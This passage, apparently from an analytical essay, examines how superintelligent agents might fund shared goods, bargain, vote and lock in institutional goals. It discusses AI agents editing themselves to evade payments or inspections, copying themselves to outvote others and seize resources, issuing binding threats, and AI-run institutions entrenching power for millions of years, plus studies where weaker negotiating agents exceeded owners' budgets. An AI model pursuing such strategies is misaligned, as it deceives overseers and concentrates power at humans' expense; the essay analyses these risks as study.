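In this model, an optimiser that gave all ten billion people equal weight would make the same choice as the ten billion acting together. The choice depends on how many people's aims count, even if a single machine makes it. But if one person's weight were more than twice the average, the optimiser would spend everything beyond basic goods on that person's simulations.

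The conclusion about spreading power also depends on people's preferences. Many people today give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does. If they go on doing this, coordination won't change how much they give. In other cases, a single ruler contributes more to shared goods than a group would. Suppose there are 100 units and each person wants one for themselves before contributing to shared goods. A single ruler leaves 99 units for shared goods, whereas 50 people leave only 50. In the cases Forethought checked, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading power sometimes did.

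A single ruler might also contribute to shared goods because its choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe or multiverse may contain huge numbers of agents who reason alike, so a ruler who builds consensium has evidence that many of them are building it too. Free-riding would be evidence that they aren't, which removes the temptation to do it. But this works only for rulers who accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that their decisions are correlated with those of distant strangers.

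Finally, people may agree in valuing things that are not good. Forethought's examples are excessive punishment and leaving large regions of space as nature reserves, which it counts as worth nothing. In the model, a society could get more of what its members agree on, but this is an improvement only if those things are worth having.

### Can contracts replace taxes?

Forethought at first expected superintelligent agents to fund such goods by contract. The obvious tool is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one person who is stubborn or has been misjudged can stop the deal. If 90% is enough, each person can hope that the others will reach 90% without them.

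In one example, 1,000 people each value a dollar of consensium at one cent, and the contract takes effect if 900 of them sign. Each signer would then pay 1 dollar for a benefit worth 9 dollars. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value a dollar of consensium at a thousandth of a cent, each signer would get a benefit worth 900 dollars for 1 dollar, but the chance of success is about 0.001%. The chance is so low because, with so many people, hardly anyone expects their own signature to determine whether the contract takes effect.

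These figures are for contracts that people can sign only once, without seeing what the others do. Agents who deal with each other repeatedly could punish those who don't contribute, and Forethought has looked less closely at such arrangements.

Agents that can edit themselves have another way to avoid paying. If D expects a contract for the common project, it could change itself to stop valuing the project. The others would then have no reason to offer D a deal, but they would still build the project that the original D wanted. They could promise in advance to include anyone who had ever valued the project, but then D would have a reason to edit itself before they made the promise. A tax on everyone removes this incentive, since D would have to pay regardless of what it valued.

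### Deals that fail because each side hides its price

Bargaining over private goods can also waste resources. The Coase theorem assumes there are no transaction costs, but even agents who can negotiate instantly may hide how much they want something.

Suppose a seller owns one object that it can't divide. Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but only knows the range in which the other's value lies. The two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and both sides care only about their average gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

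- Both sides join voluntarily, so neither expects to lose once it knows its own value.
- No outsider adds money.
- The buyer gets the object whenever it values the object more than the seller does, and otherwise the seller keeps it.

In the standard example, the seller's and buyer's values for an object are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though trading would have created a gain of 0.2.

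With these strategies, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary procedure without a subsidy gets a higher average gain. If $s$ is the difference between the two values, the average gain is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} s\,(1-s)\,ds = \frac{9}{64} \approx 0.141.$$

If the two sides made every worthwhile deal, the average gain would be 1/6, or about 0.167. The best procedure achieves about 84% of that. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

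Even a fixed price of 0.5, which each side can only accept or reject, captures 75% of the possible gains from trade. More generally, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

A subsidy could make the missing deals happen, but it would be expensive. A broker could charge the buyer what the seller says the object is worth, and pay the seller what the buyer says it is worth. Neither side could then improve its price by lying. With values of 0.4 and 0.6, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.6, and the broker adds 0.2. On average, the broker adds 1/6 per pair of traders, which is as much value as the trades create. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

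Who starts with a right also matters more when information is hidden. In a related model, *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) finds that even the most efficient procedure is biased towards the status quo. If the factory in Coase's example starts with the right to emit smoke, it may keep emitting more than it would if each side knew the other's costs.

### Which assumptions superintelligent agents could escape

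The most direct solution is for both sides to reveal their values. A program they both trust could inspect the values and set a price halfway between them. A buyer that badly wants the object would prefer not to be inspected, but refusing would suggest that its value is high, because a buyer with a low value would be glad to prove it. This method requires agents whose values an inspector can read, and some protection against a buyer that edits itself to want the object less just before the inspection and changes back afterwards.

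Competition also reduces the problem. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, study traders who misrepresent their preferences to influence a market price. As the market grows, each trader has less influence and the outcome approaches efficiency. Superintelligent agents could trade energy or computing power in large markets, but two agents that share a border can only bargain with each other over where to draw it.

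If the values aren't independent, each side's report contains information about the other's value. In 1992 McAfee and Philip Reny showed how to use this information to reward honesty, by making each side's payment depend on the other's report. Two agents with similar information about a star's energy output might be able to use such payments.

Attitudes to risk can also change the result. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. This wouldn't help agents who value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, since they don't mind risk. Forethought thinks such agents could end up controlling most resources, because they would trade safe claims nearby for larger but riskier ones in distant space.

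Collective control can drop the condition that both sides join voluntarily. As Myerson and Satterthwaite note, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures that need no subsidy but leave some participants expecting to lose. A society could vote to make its members use one. Agents who bargain could also agree to use one, if they signed up before they knew what each object would be worth to them. They could all expect to gain at that point, but they would need a way to stop anyone from leaving when a particular deal went badly.

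### Prices and planners

An optimiser could move an object to whoever values it most without waiting for a deal, as long as it knew how much each agent valued it. Hayek thought central planners lack this kind of local knowledge. In a market, prices let people respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. If a mine collapses and copper becomes more expensive, a builder who can easily use aluminium will switch, and one who can't will pay more.

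Goldstein and Salib accept that a capable AI could process far more data than a human planner, but they point out that it would still have to get the data. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can't easily put it into words. A worker may not be able to say how much extra pay would persuade her to move to another city until she gets an offer. In later work, Hayek made the stronger claim that some of this information doesn't exist until people face real prices and make choices.

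This argument is weaker for software agents. A planner could copy an agent, present thousands of offers to the copy and see which ones it accepts. That would reveal tacit preferences, and even create new information, without a market. But the agents would have to let the planner copy them, and each test would use about as much computing power as running the agent. If the agents are nearly as complex as the planner, it may take less computing power to show them prices and let them choose. If the planner asks for reports instead, the agents have the same reasons to lie as Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders.

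Even a planner that knew everything couldn't make every agent better off than an efficient market would. If it could, each agent would prefer its share under the plan to what it had bought in the market, so it must have been unable to afford that share at market prices. Together, the planned shares would then cost more than everything the agents own, so there wouldn't be enough goods to carry out the plan. This is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a perfect planner could at best reach a similar outcome at a lower running cost, and they expect the costs of using markets to fall too.

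The proof assumes that nothing an agent buys affects anyone else. The common project violates this assumption, so a planner could improve on the market there. But Goldstein and Salib would have an elected government pay for such projects, so a planner would have to do better than markets and a government together. How hard that is depends on how well voters choose projects.

A market can also be efficient and very unequal. According to the second fundamental theorem, under suitable conditions a government can reach any efficient outcome by first moving wealth between people and then letting them trade. But these transfers must not depend on anything people can change. If the government taxes income, for example, people may work less. To set the right transfers, it would need to know what people could earn and what they want, which is much of the information that planners are said to lack.

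### Agents who always want more

The gains from trade may be small if each agent wants as many resources as possible. Suppose A and B each value the hundredth galaxy as much as the first, and don't care when they get it. If A gives B a galaxy, B gains only as much as A loses. No other division is better for both, so they keep what they started with. Goldstein and Salib attribute this worry to William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse.

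They reply that the amount of resources isn't fixed, because agents can specialise and invent things. Suppose A would need 10 years to develop better engines and 30 years to learn to turn matter into computers efficiently, while B would need 30 years for the engines and 10 for the computers. Alone, each would need 40 years. If each does what it is faster at and they share the results, each has both technologies after 10 years. They can then reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range as the universe expands.

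This reply is correct, but the gain may be tiny for very patient agents. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so saving 30 years would preserve about six parts in a billion. An invention that doubles the value of every galaxy would matter far more, but only if the agents couldn't each have made it alone, since otherwise trade would again only save time.

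Agents can also trade over what they do with their galaxies. In an example from Forethought, one owner cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. The first could make its society a little freer in exchange for the second making its own a little happier. Even if both galaxies ended up nearly perfect by both standards, each owner would get only about twice as much value as before. A hundredfold gain from such trades would require a society that was nearly perfect by a hundred different standards.

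Shared goods have no such limit. When a million owners each switch to consensium, the gain is a thousandfold because they all value it at least a little. Agents who value resources in this way have little to gain from swapping galaxies, but possibly a great deal from pooling resources for a shared good, which is the kind of deal that bargaining handles worst.

### Experiments with institutions for AI agents

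Researchers have begun to test how much the organisation of AI agents affects what they achieve. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) compares a single agent with groups of agents modelled on seven historical governments, using three language models and two sets of tasks. The first set, PinchBench, has 23 tasks such as managing a calendar, drafting emails and researching on the web. The table shows the average PinchBench scores, in percent.

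| Model for the institution | Organisation | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin and Han China | Specialists work in sequence, with an observer | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Specialists work in sequence | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Specialists work in a longer sequence | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
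| Tang China | A reviewer can send plans back, and six ministries carry them out | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | Five reviewers can each stop a task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Four domains work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven citizens vote | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Each model's best and worst scores are 57 to 61 points apart, and each model does best under a different institution. The Tang system has the highest score with MiniMax and the lowest with Gemini. With Kimi, the Tang system's reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps without approval.

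The gaps were much smaller on the second set, ClaweBench, which has 104 longer tasks. Each model's best and worst scores were only 8 to 12 points apart, and simple sequences of specialists did best. Fei and colleagues suggest that the model's own planning ability matters more on hard tasks. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) examines when a change of structure repairs a group's failures and when stronger reasoning could do so instead. If reasoning can replace structure, superintelligent agents might depend less on how a task is organised.

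The large gaps on PinchBench may also have causes other than the institutions. With MiniMax, the Tang system used about 92,000 tokens (chunks of text a model processes) per task, while the single agent used about 9,000. The agents also received different instructions to suit their historical roles. Each combination of model and institution was run in full only once, and because there are only 23 tasks, a single task can change the average by more than 4 points.

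Even a perfect version of this experiment would show little about whole societies. The agents worked on tasks that someone else had set, owned nothing that others could tax or seize, and had no conflicting aims to settle. The Athenian voters judged proposals for completing a task, so their scores are almost no evidence of how well a democracy would choose public goods or get its members to fund them.

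Market experiments address the question more directly. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept supply and demand the same in a small market of language-model agents and changed only the rules of exchange, which ranged from a central market that matches all offers to bargaining between pairs. The agents behaved differently under different rules. A society that chose bargaining would therefore still have to choose which form of bargaining to use.

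There is also some evidence about shared resources. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues in which people drew on a common pool. They got 37% of the possible benefit without communication, but 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties. In a 2025 replication with language models, agents reached 100% when they had both agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk. The groups were small, which makes it easy to see who has taken too much.

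Ruan and Zhang plan to test much larger societies of 50 to 1,000 agents that share a pool of resources. The agents would write their own working rules as programs on a public blockchain, and humans would judge disputes. Ruan and Zhang predict, for example, that agents will follow rules enforced by programs more often than rules that appear only in their instructions. They have not yet reported results from the main experiment.

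## How each arrangement treats weak parties

When A holds 50 units and B and C hold 20 each, the three agents produce the most, a total of 108, by putting everything into the common project. They may still disagree about how to divide that total, because people use "fair" in at least three ways. Equal say means each agent has the same power over the decision. Equal gain means each agent gains the same amount over what it would get alone. Protecting a minimum means no agent falls below a certain level, however the rest is divided.

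If the agents can transfer what they get from the project, these ideas could lead to the following totals.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal say: B and C vote that everyone contributes everything | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Equal gain: everyone gets 6 more than alone | 56 | 26 | 26 |
| A minimum of 30 for everyone, with the rest going to A | 48 | 30 | 30 |

Of the three divisions, A would voluntarily accept only equal gain, because the other two leave it with less than 50. Bargaining therefore suits agents who think fairness means equal gain. But if the disagreement point from which they measure gains is unfair, equal gain is unfair too.

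### How an unused threat pays

In the original version of the common project, each agent holds 30 units and would end up with 36 under a deal. Suppose A builds a weapon and threatens to use it if B and C refuse its terms. If A used it, B and C would lose 10 units each and A would lose 2. Without a deal, A would now end up with 28 units and the others with 20 each.

Nash's solution picks the deal with the largest product of gains. B and C contribute everything, and if A contributes $x$, A ends up with $54 - 0.6x$ and the others with $24 + 0.4x$ each. The product of the gains is

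$$(26 - 0.6x)\,(4 + 0.4x)^2,$$

which is largest when $x = 18.4/0.72 \approx 25.6$.

| | No deal: A, B, C | Nash's solution: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Without the weapon | 30, 30, 30 | 36, 36, 36 |
| With the weapon | 28, 20, 20 | 38.7, 34.2, 34.2 |

A gains 2.7 and the others lose 1.8 each, although A never uses the weapon. If the agents could transfer units after the project, the effect would be larger. A would get 41.3 and each of the others would get 33.3.

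In 1953 Nash extended his theory to cases like this by having agents first choose binding threats and then bargain. The threats have to be binding because, if B and C refused, A would do better to keep its 30 units than to spend 2 on hurting them. An agent whose code the others can read could prove that it would carry out its threat.

If all three agents build the weapon, nobody gets better terms. Each would end up with 8 if they all used it, so their positions are equal again and the deal goes back to 36 each. But each would now lose 28 instead of 6 if negotiations failed.

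Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that weighting agents by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". They add that it gives no guidance to a powerful agent who wants to help the vulnerable whether or not the vulnerable can offer anything in return.

### Refusing or discounting threats

B and C could bargain as if A had no weapon and use Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. A gets 38.7 if they give in and 28 if they refuse, so refusing a little over a quarter of the time would leave A with less than 36 on average. As before, A has to learn of the policy before it binds itself to attack. Otherwise, B and C each lose 14.2 every time they refuse.

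The agents could also agree on a bargaining rule that ignores threats. The rule would define the disagreement point as what each agent would get if the others left it alone, which is 30 here with or without the weapon. But the agents would have to agree on what counts as leaving someone alone. Suppose A supplies the electricity for B's computers and says it will stop unless B accepts its terms. This is a threat if B has a right to the electricity. Otherwise, A is only declining to trade. Bargaining can't settle whether B has that right, because the rule needs an agreed set of rights before bargaining can start.

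The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed using what he calls surrogate goals to make threats less destructive. B would change itself to care as much about the deletion of some meaningless file as about losing 10 units. If A finds the file at least as easy to threaten, A can do that instead, and nothing of value is lost if the negotiation fails. But B would still give in as often as before, so the terms would be no fairer.

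*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI seems especially useful for enforcing agreements, but that it is less clear how much it would help agents reach them. Bostrom and Shulman think it could correct biased reasoning, and that credible commitments might discourage hard bargaining that leaves everyone worse off. In the example, the same power to commit makes A's threat believable, so it helps weak parties only if they commit first or if everyone agrees on limits.

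### The orangutan objection

B and C have some power over A because the project isn't worthwhile without them. Much weaker parties might have nothing that the strong agents want. Voluntary trade has done a great deal for humans but very little for orangutans. Orangutans can do some things that humans can't, but people cleared their forests anyway. Critics of voluntary cooperation expect superintelligent agents to treat humans the same way, even if those agents deal honestly with each other.

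One reply is that humans could still earn a living through comparative advantage, like the accountant in the earlier example. Suppose an hour of an AI's time can produce either 1,000 dollars' worth of research or ten machine repairs. A human who repairs one machine an hour could then earn up to 100 dollars an hour, or up to 1,000 dollars if the research became ten times as valuable.

Goldstein and Salib point out that this reverses if humans need the same scarce inputs as the AIs. Suppose the energy needed to support the human for that hour could instead run the AI for 12 minutes. The energy would then be worth 200 dollars in research, but the human earns at most 100, so the human can't afford to live. More valuable research doesn't help, because it raises both amounts in proportion. Wages could also collapse if AIs ran out of valuable work, or if explaining a task to a human took more resources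 than doing it. Difficulty explaining tasks is probably a large part of why people don't employ orangutans. But Goldstein and Salib note that this difficulty would also give humans and AIs an economic reason to enhance human abilities.

The other reply is that humans can have legal rights, whereas orangutans never had a legal claim to their forests. Humans with enforceable property rights could live on income from land and machines even if nobody wanted to hire them. People who own nothing would need redistribution, and Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand it because they don't want to starve. With enough redistribution, ordinary people would remain the economy's main customers, and their preferences would still shape what AIs produce.

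A government funded by taxes from AI might stop caring about its citizens, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib answer that those states own the oil and need only a few people to extract it. If many citizens owned the AIs, the government would depend on those citizens to pay taxes and keep production going. This answer is weaker if the government has AI police who can seize the machines. Property rights and taxes also need a state, so they don't help humans in a society with no central authority.

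Even people with secure rights can agree to trades that leave them worse off, because people misjudge what they are buying and a superintelligent seller could take advantage of this. To prevent such trades, somebody would have to work out which ones are good for people, which voluntary trade was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When one side has the better negotiator

People could hire AI agents to protect them from bad deals, but then the outcome may depend on who has the better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, and the agents then negotiated with no human involvement. The researchers ran the market four times, and in two of the runs they randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model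 at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got 2.68 dollars more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid 2.45 dollars less. The average price was about 20 dollars, so having the better agent was worth 12% to 13% of the price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. In one case, the same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did.

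People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. These were colleagues who had volunteered to trade mostly cheap goods, so the gap could be different in other markets. Still, the ratings support the worry that people can consent to a deal, and even be satisfied with it, without knowing they could have done better.

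*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, simulated older models bargaining over cars, electronics and property. Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than in deals between two strong agents, and weak sellers accepted about 7% to 14% less. These percentages refer to the price, so a seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage. If an item cost the seller 80 and would have sold for 100, a 14% lower price would cut the profit from 20 to 6.

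Weak agents also exceeded their owners' budgets more often. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had an over-budget rate of 11.8%, against 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, which Zhu and colleagues used as their strong negotiator. Some buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price. Agents with low budgets overspent more often, so these mistakes could be worst for the people who can least afford them.

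The more capable model doesn't always win, though. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied supply-chain negotiations and found that a model's provider was a more reliable predictor of its gains than its capability rank. The level of patience set in the prompt had the most influence on the division, accounting for 90% of the explained variance, and the best setting depended on the role and the model. A person with a weaker agent might therefore recover some of the loss through better instructions, although in Anthropic's market, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

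Present models also make poor use of a strong disagreement point. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave negotiators strong or weak alternatives to a deal, and the models largely ignored them. Sellers with weak alternatives still opened with extremely high prices, and models conceded more when their alternatives were strong than when they were weak. Superintelligent agents presumably wouldn't make this mistake, so weak parties might do worse against them than these experiments suggest.

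### Copied voters

Under collective control, a member's power comes from its vote, so weak and strong members have equal power as long as neither can create more votes. If A makes two copies of itself and each gets a vote, A's side holds three of the five votes. If the copies care only about A's total and members can vote only on contributions, A's side can make B and C contribute everything while A contributes nothing. A then gets 54 instead of 36, and B and C get 24 each. If members can also vote to seize units, A can take all 90.

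Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. In an earlier paper, they ask what humans would do if they could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that societies would ration permits to have children or require parents to put up money in advance for each child's needs. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, each person might have to share one vote with all their copies.

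Goldstein and Salib also consider limits on reproduction and suggest other remedies. A society could cap AIs' combined share of the vote, or deny the vote to AIs that only do what a particular person tells them. It could also require random differences in outlook between an AI and its offspring, or put some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary majorities.

| Remedy | Suggested by | Effect on A's side | Main difficulty |
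|---|---|---|---|
| Copies share their creator's vote | Shulman and Bostrom | It keeps one vote of three | A copy that comes to disagree with A has only a third of a vote |
| Limits on copying | Shulman and Bostrom; Goldstein and Salib | It can't make copies freely | Someone has to inspect every computer that could run a copy |
| A cap on AIs' share of the vote | Goldstein and Salib | It depends on the cap and on how many other AIs there are | The cap doesn't protect AIs from one another |
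| No vote for AIs that do a principal's bidding | Goldstein and Salib | It keeps one vote of three if the rule covers copies | Agreement can look like obedience |
| Random differences between an AI and its offspring | Goldstein and Salib | Some copies may vote against A | Someone has to check that the differences are real |
| Entrenched rights | Goldstein and Salib | It wins votes but can take less | Someone has to enforce the rights against a majority |

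A cap on the AIs' share of the vote works best for protecting humans as a group. Suppose A and B are AIs, C is human, and AIs can hold at most two thirds of the vote. If A makes three copies of itself, there are five AIs, and A's side holds four fifths of their two thirds, or 53% of all votes. C still has a third, but B's share falls to 13%, and A's side can outvote B and C combined. A cap below one half would prevent this, but then AIs could never outvote humans, however many there were. The cap has no effect if all the members are AIs.

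Excluding obedient AIs makes sense because their votes would duplicate those of the people they serve. An exact copy of A is a harder case, since it wants the same things as A but obeys nobody. One way to tell them apart is that an obedient AI would follow its principal if the principal changed its mind, whereas a copy might not follow A. Sharing a vote seems better suited to copies, and exclusion to obedient AIs.

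Entrenched rights let A's side win but make winning less valuable. If B and C each have the guarantee of 30 described earlier, A can get at most 45. A's gain from copying falls to 9, compared with 18 when members can vote only on contributions and 54 when they can also seize units. Goldstein and Salib think many of the other remedies would also need to be entrenched, because otherwise A's side could repeal them as soon as it had a majority. They cite the argument that all parties should prefer such rules if gaming the vote takes a lot of resources, may not work and could destroy what they share. This argument is more convincing before any agent knows it would win.

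Limits on copying may require intrusive inspections, because a private computer could run a population of voters. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that examines the machine, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories. Its code could be open so that both sides could check how it works.

These remedies may be unfair to the copies. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence, so a copy with a third of a vote could reasonably complain. Bostrom and Shulman argue that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that giving illegally mass-produced copies less political power would remove a reason to make them. This deterrent might be necessary, but it would penalise copies that had no part in the crime.

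### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

An optimiser has to decide how much a gain for one agent matters compared with a gain for another. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify this, so someone has to choose a common scale for the agents' utility functions.

Suppose A and B share a laboratory and the optimiser has to choose one of four projects for it. Two scales both seem to treat the agents equally:

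- **Worst to best.** Each agent's worst project counts as 0 and its best as 1, so the optimiser divides both agents' scores by 10.
- **Gain over a random choice.** The difference between an agent's best project and the average of all four counts as 1. A's average is 2.5, so the optimiser divides its scores by 7.5. B's average is 5, so it divides B's scores by 5.

| Project | A's score | B's score | Sum on the first scale | Sum on the second scale |
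|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.53 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| R | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's favourite, P, wins on the first scale, and B's favourite, Q, wins on the second. The agents' preferences don't show which scale is right, so whoever picks the scale decides which agent gets its favourite.

Shulman and Bostrom find three faults with scales that try to give everyone equal say. A simple system, such as a digital thermostat, might count as much as a complex mind. The scales leave out emotions and the other signs people use to judge how badly someone wants something. A powerful agent with good alternatives gets no more weight than a weak one, so it may refuse to take part. Weights based on bargaining power would avoid the third problem, but an agent could then increase its weight by building a weapon, as A did.

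### Agents with very intense preferences

The builders could instead try to measure how much each agent benefits. If C gets 34% more benefit than the others from everything, its share of the total weight exceeds the 0.4 threshold found earlier. The optimiser gives C all 90 units and leaves A and B with nothing.

Diminishing returns make this less extreme. Suppose there is no common project, each agent's benefit grows with the square root of its units, and C gets ten times as much benefit as the others from the same amount. The optimiser then gives C about 88 units and the others 0.9 each.

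Nozick called a being like C a "utility monster". Shulman and Bostrom prefer "super-beneficiary", for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe many ways to make one. A digital mind could need much less energy than a human, or run thousands of times faster and so fit thousands of years of experience into a single year. It could feel pleasures beyond the human range. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, its creators could give it wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

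*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also counts rapid reproduction among these ways. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses one being that outweighs humans with many beings that together outweigh them. The two cases need different remedies. Limits on copying can prevent an enormous population of ordinary minds, but they do nothing about a single mind with enormous claims. That requires limiting the weight given to its claims or guaranteeing a minimum for everyone else.

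### Guaranteeing a minimum

Guaranteeing weak parties a minimum share could take very little from the strong. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. If only total well-being matters, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because even 0.01% would be far more than humans have now.

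An optimiser that adds up utilities would give humans that 0.01% only if no other use of it would add more to the total. To guarantee humans that share, the builders would have to write a minimum into the objective. But a minimum can rule out gambles that everyone wants. In the earlier example, all three agents preferred a draw for 90 units to getting 20 each, but a guaranteed minimum of 20 would forbid the draw.

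Bostrom and Shulman suggest three possible minimums, and think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. The first is that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. The second would also give each person one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or 0.0008% of the total for 8 billion people. The third would leave present humanity in control of a significant fraction of those resources, such as 10%.

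A rule for sharing resources must specify who qualifies. Suppose 100 humans share a yearly fund of 1,000 units, and each needs 8 to live. If 900 digital minds join and everyone gets an equal payment, each receives 1 unit. That may be plenty for a digital mind, but the humans would starve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding this would require favouring humans over minds with at least equal status, restricting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both.

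Even a minimum that takes few resources to provide lasts only if the strong continue to respect it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans and would pass this wish on to the minds they design. They also ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it will consent. Parents teach children to respect existing customs, but many people would object to making children respectful by editing their genes. If humans relied on such a majority, their safety would depend on every later generation of digital minds keeping the values given to the first.

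## What each arrangement makes permanent

Whether digital minds could keep the values of their first generation forever depends on how well AI can preserve a goal. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, that he had no in-depth technical report to support this. The next year, *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argued in detail that an institution run by AGI, with enough power to defend itself, could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years.

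### How AI could preserve an institution's goals

Founders usually lose control of an institution because they die and their successors want other things, or read the rules differently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill builds on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument that AGI could prevent this. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The founders train an AI to understand their constitution and to want to enforce it. Its goal then consists of numbers in a computer, which software can copy exactly.
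2. The institution keeps copies in many places and uses them to repair any that suffer damage.
3. The AIs that run the institution will learn and change, so it reloads an original copy from time to time to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.
4. Every police and military AI obeys the constitution and stops anyone from building AIs that don't.
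5. No rival is strong enough to overthrow the institution from outside.

Storing the goal is the easy part. Suppose the copies correct one another by majority, as described earlier, with daily checks and the same 0.01% chance that each copy is damaged between checks. With three copies, the institution would almost certainly lose the goal within a million years. With five, the chance of losing it in that time is about 0.4%. With nine, the chance of losing it within a trillion years is only 0.05%.

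Consulting the original is harder, because a copy that has learned nothing for 3,000 years can't rule on a dispute until someone explains what has changed, and a slanted explanation could sway it. The institution could brief a thousand copies in different ways and compare their answers. But comparing them can't reveal a mistake they all share, so the process preserves whatever goal the AI learned, even if its founders intended a different one.

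### Where a dominant institution would come from

Goldstein and Salib object that the argument assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They think the likelihood of lock-in depends mainly on whether one could arise, and they don't see why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to set one up. Groups that want to make binding promises can already use contracts and legislation, which vary in how strongly and how long they bind.

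Goldstein and Salib's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the technology alone leads to lock-in. But it doesn't refute Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who claim only that a dominant institution could preserve its goals if it existed. The historical record is also weak evidence against this claim, because no past ruler had soldiers and officials who would stay loyal forever.

Lock-in may not need a dominant institution. MacAskill points out that a single country could make its own constitution permanent, which would matter as long as the country kept a share of world power. Two countries could also make a treaty permanent if each could verify that all of the other's military AIs would enforce it.

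A ruler might also become dominant gradually, without a founding agreement. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period. If this risk halves with each new period, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10% per period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which total about 10,000 years. So the rulers have to remove threats faster than new ones appear. MacAskill thinks they might manage this, partly because a society that has made nearly every possible invention would face few surprises.

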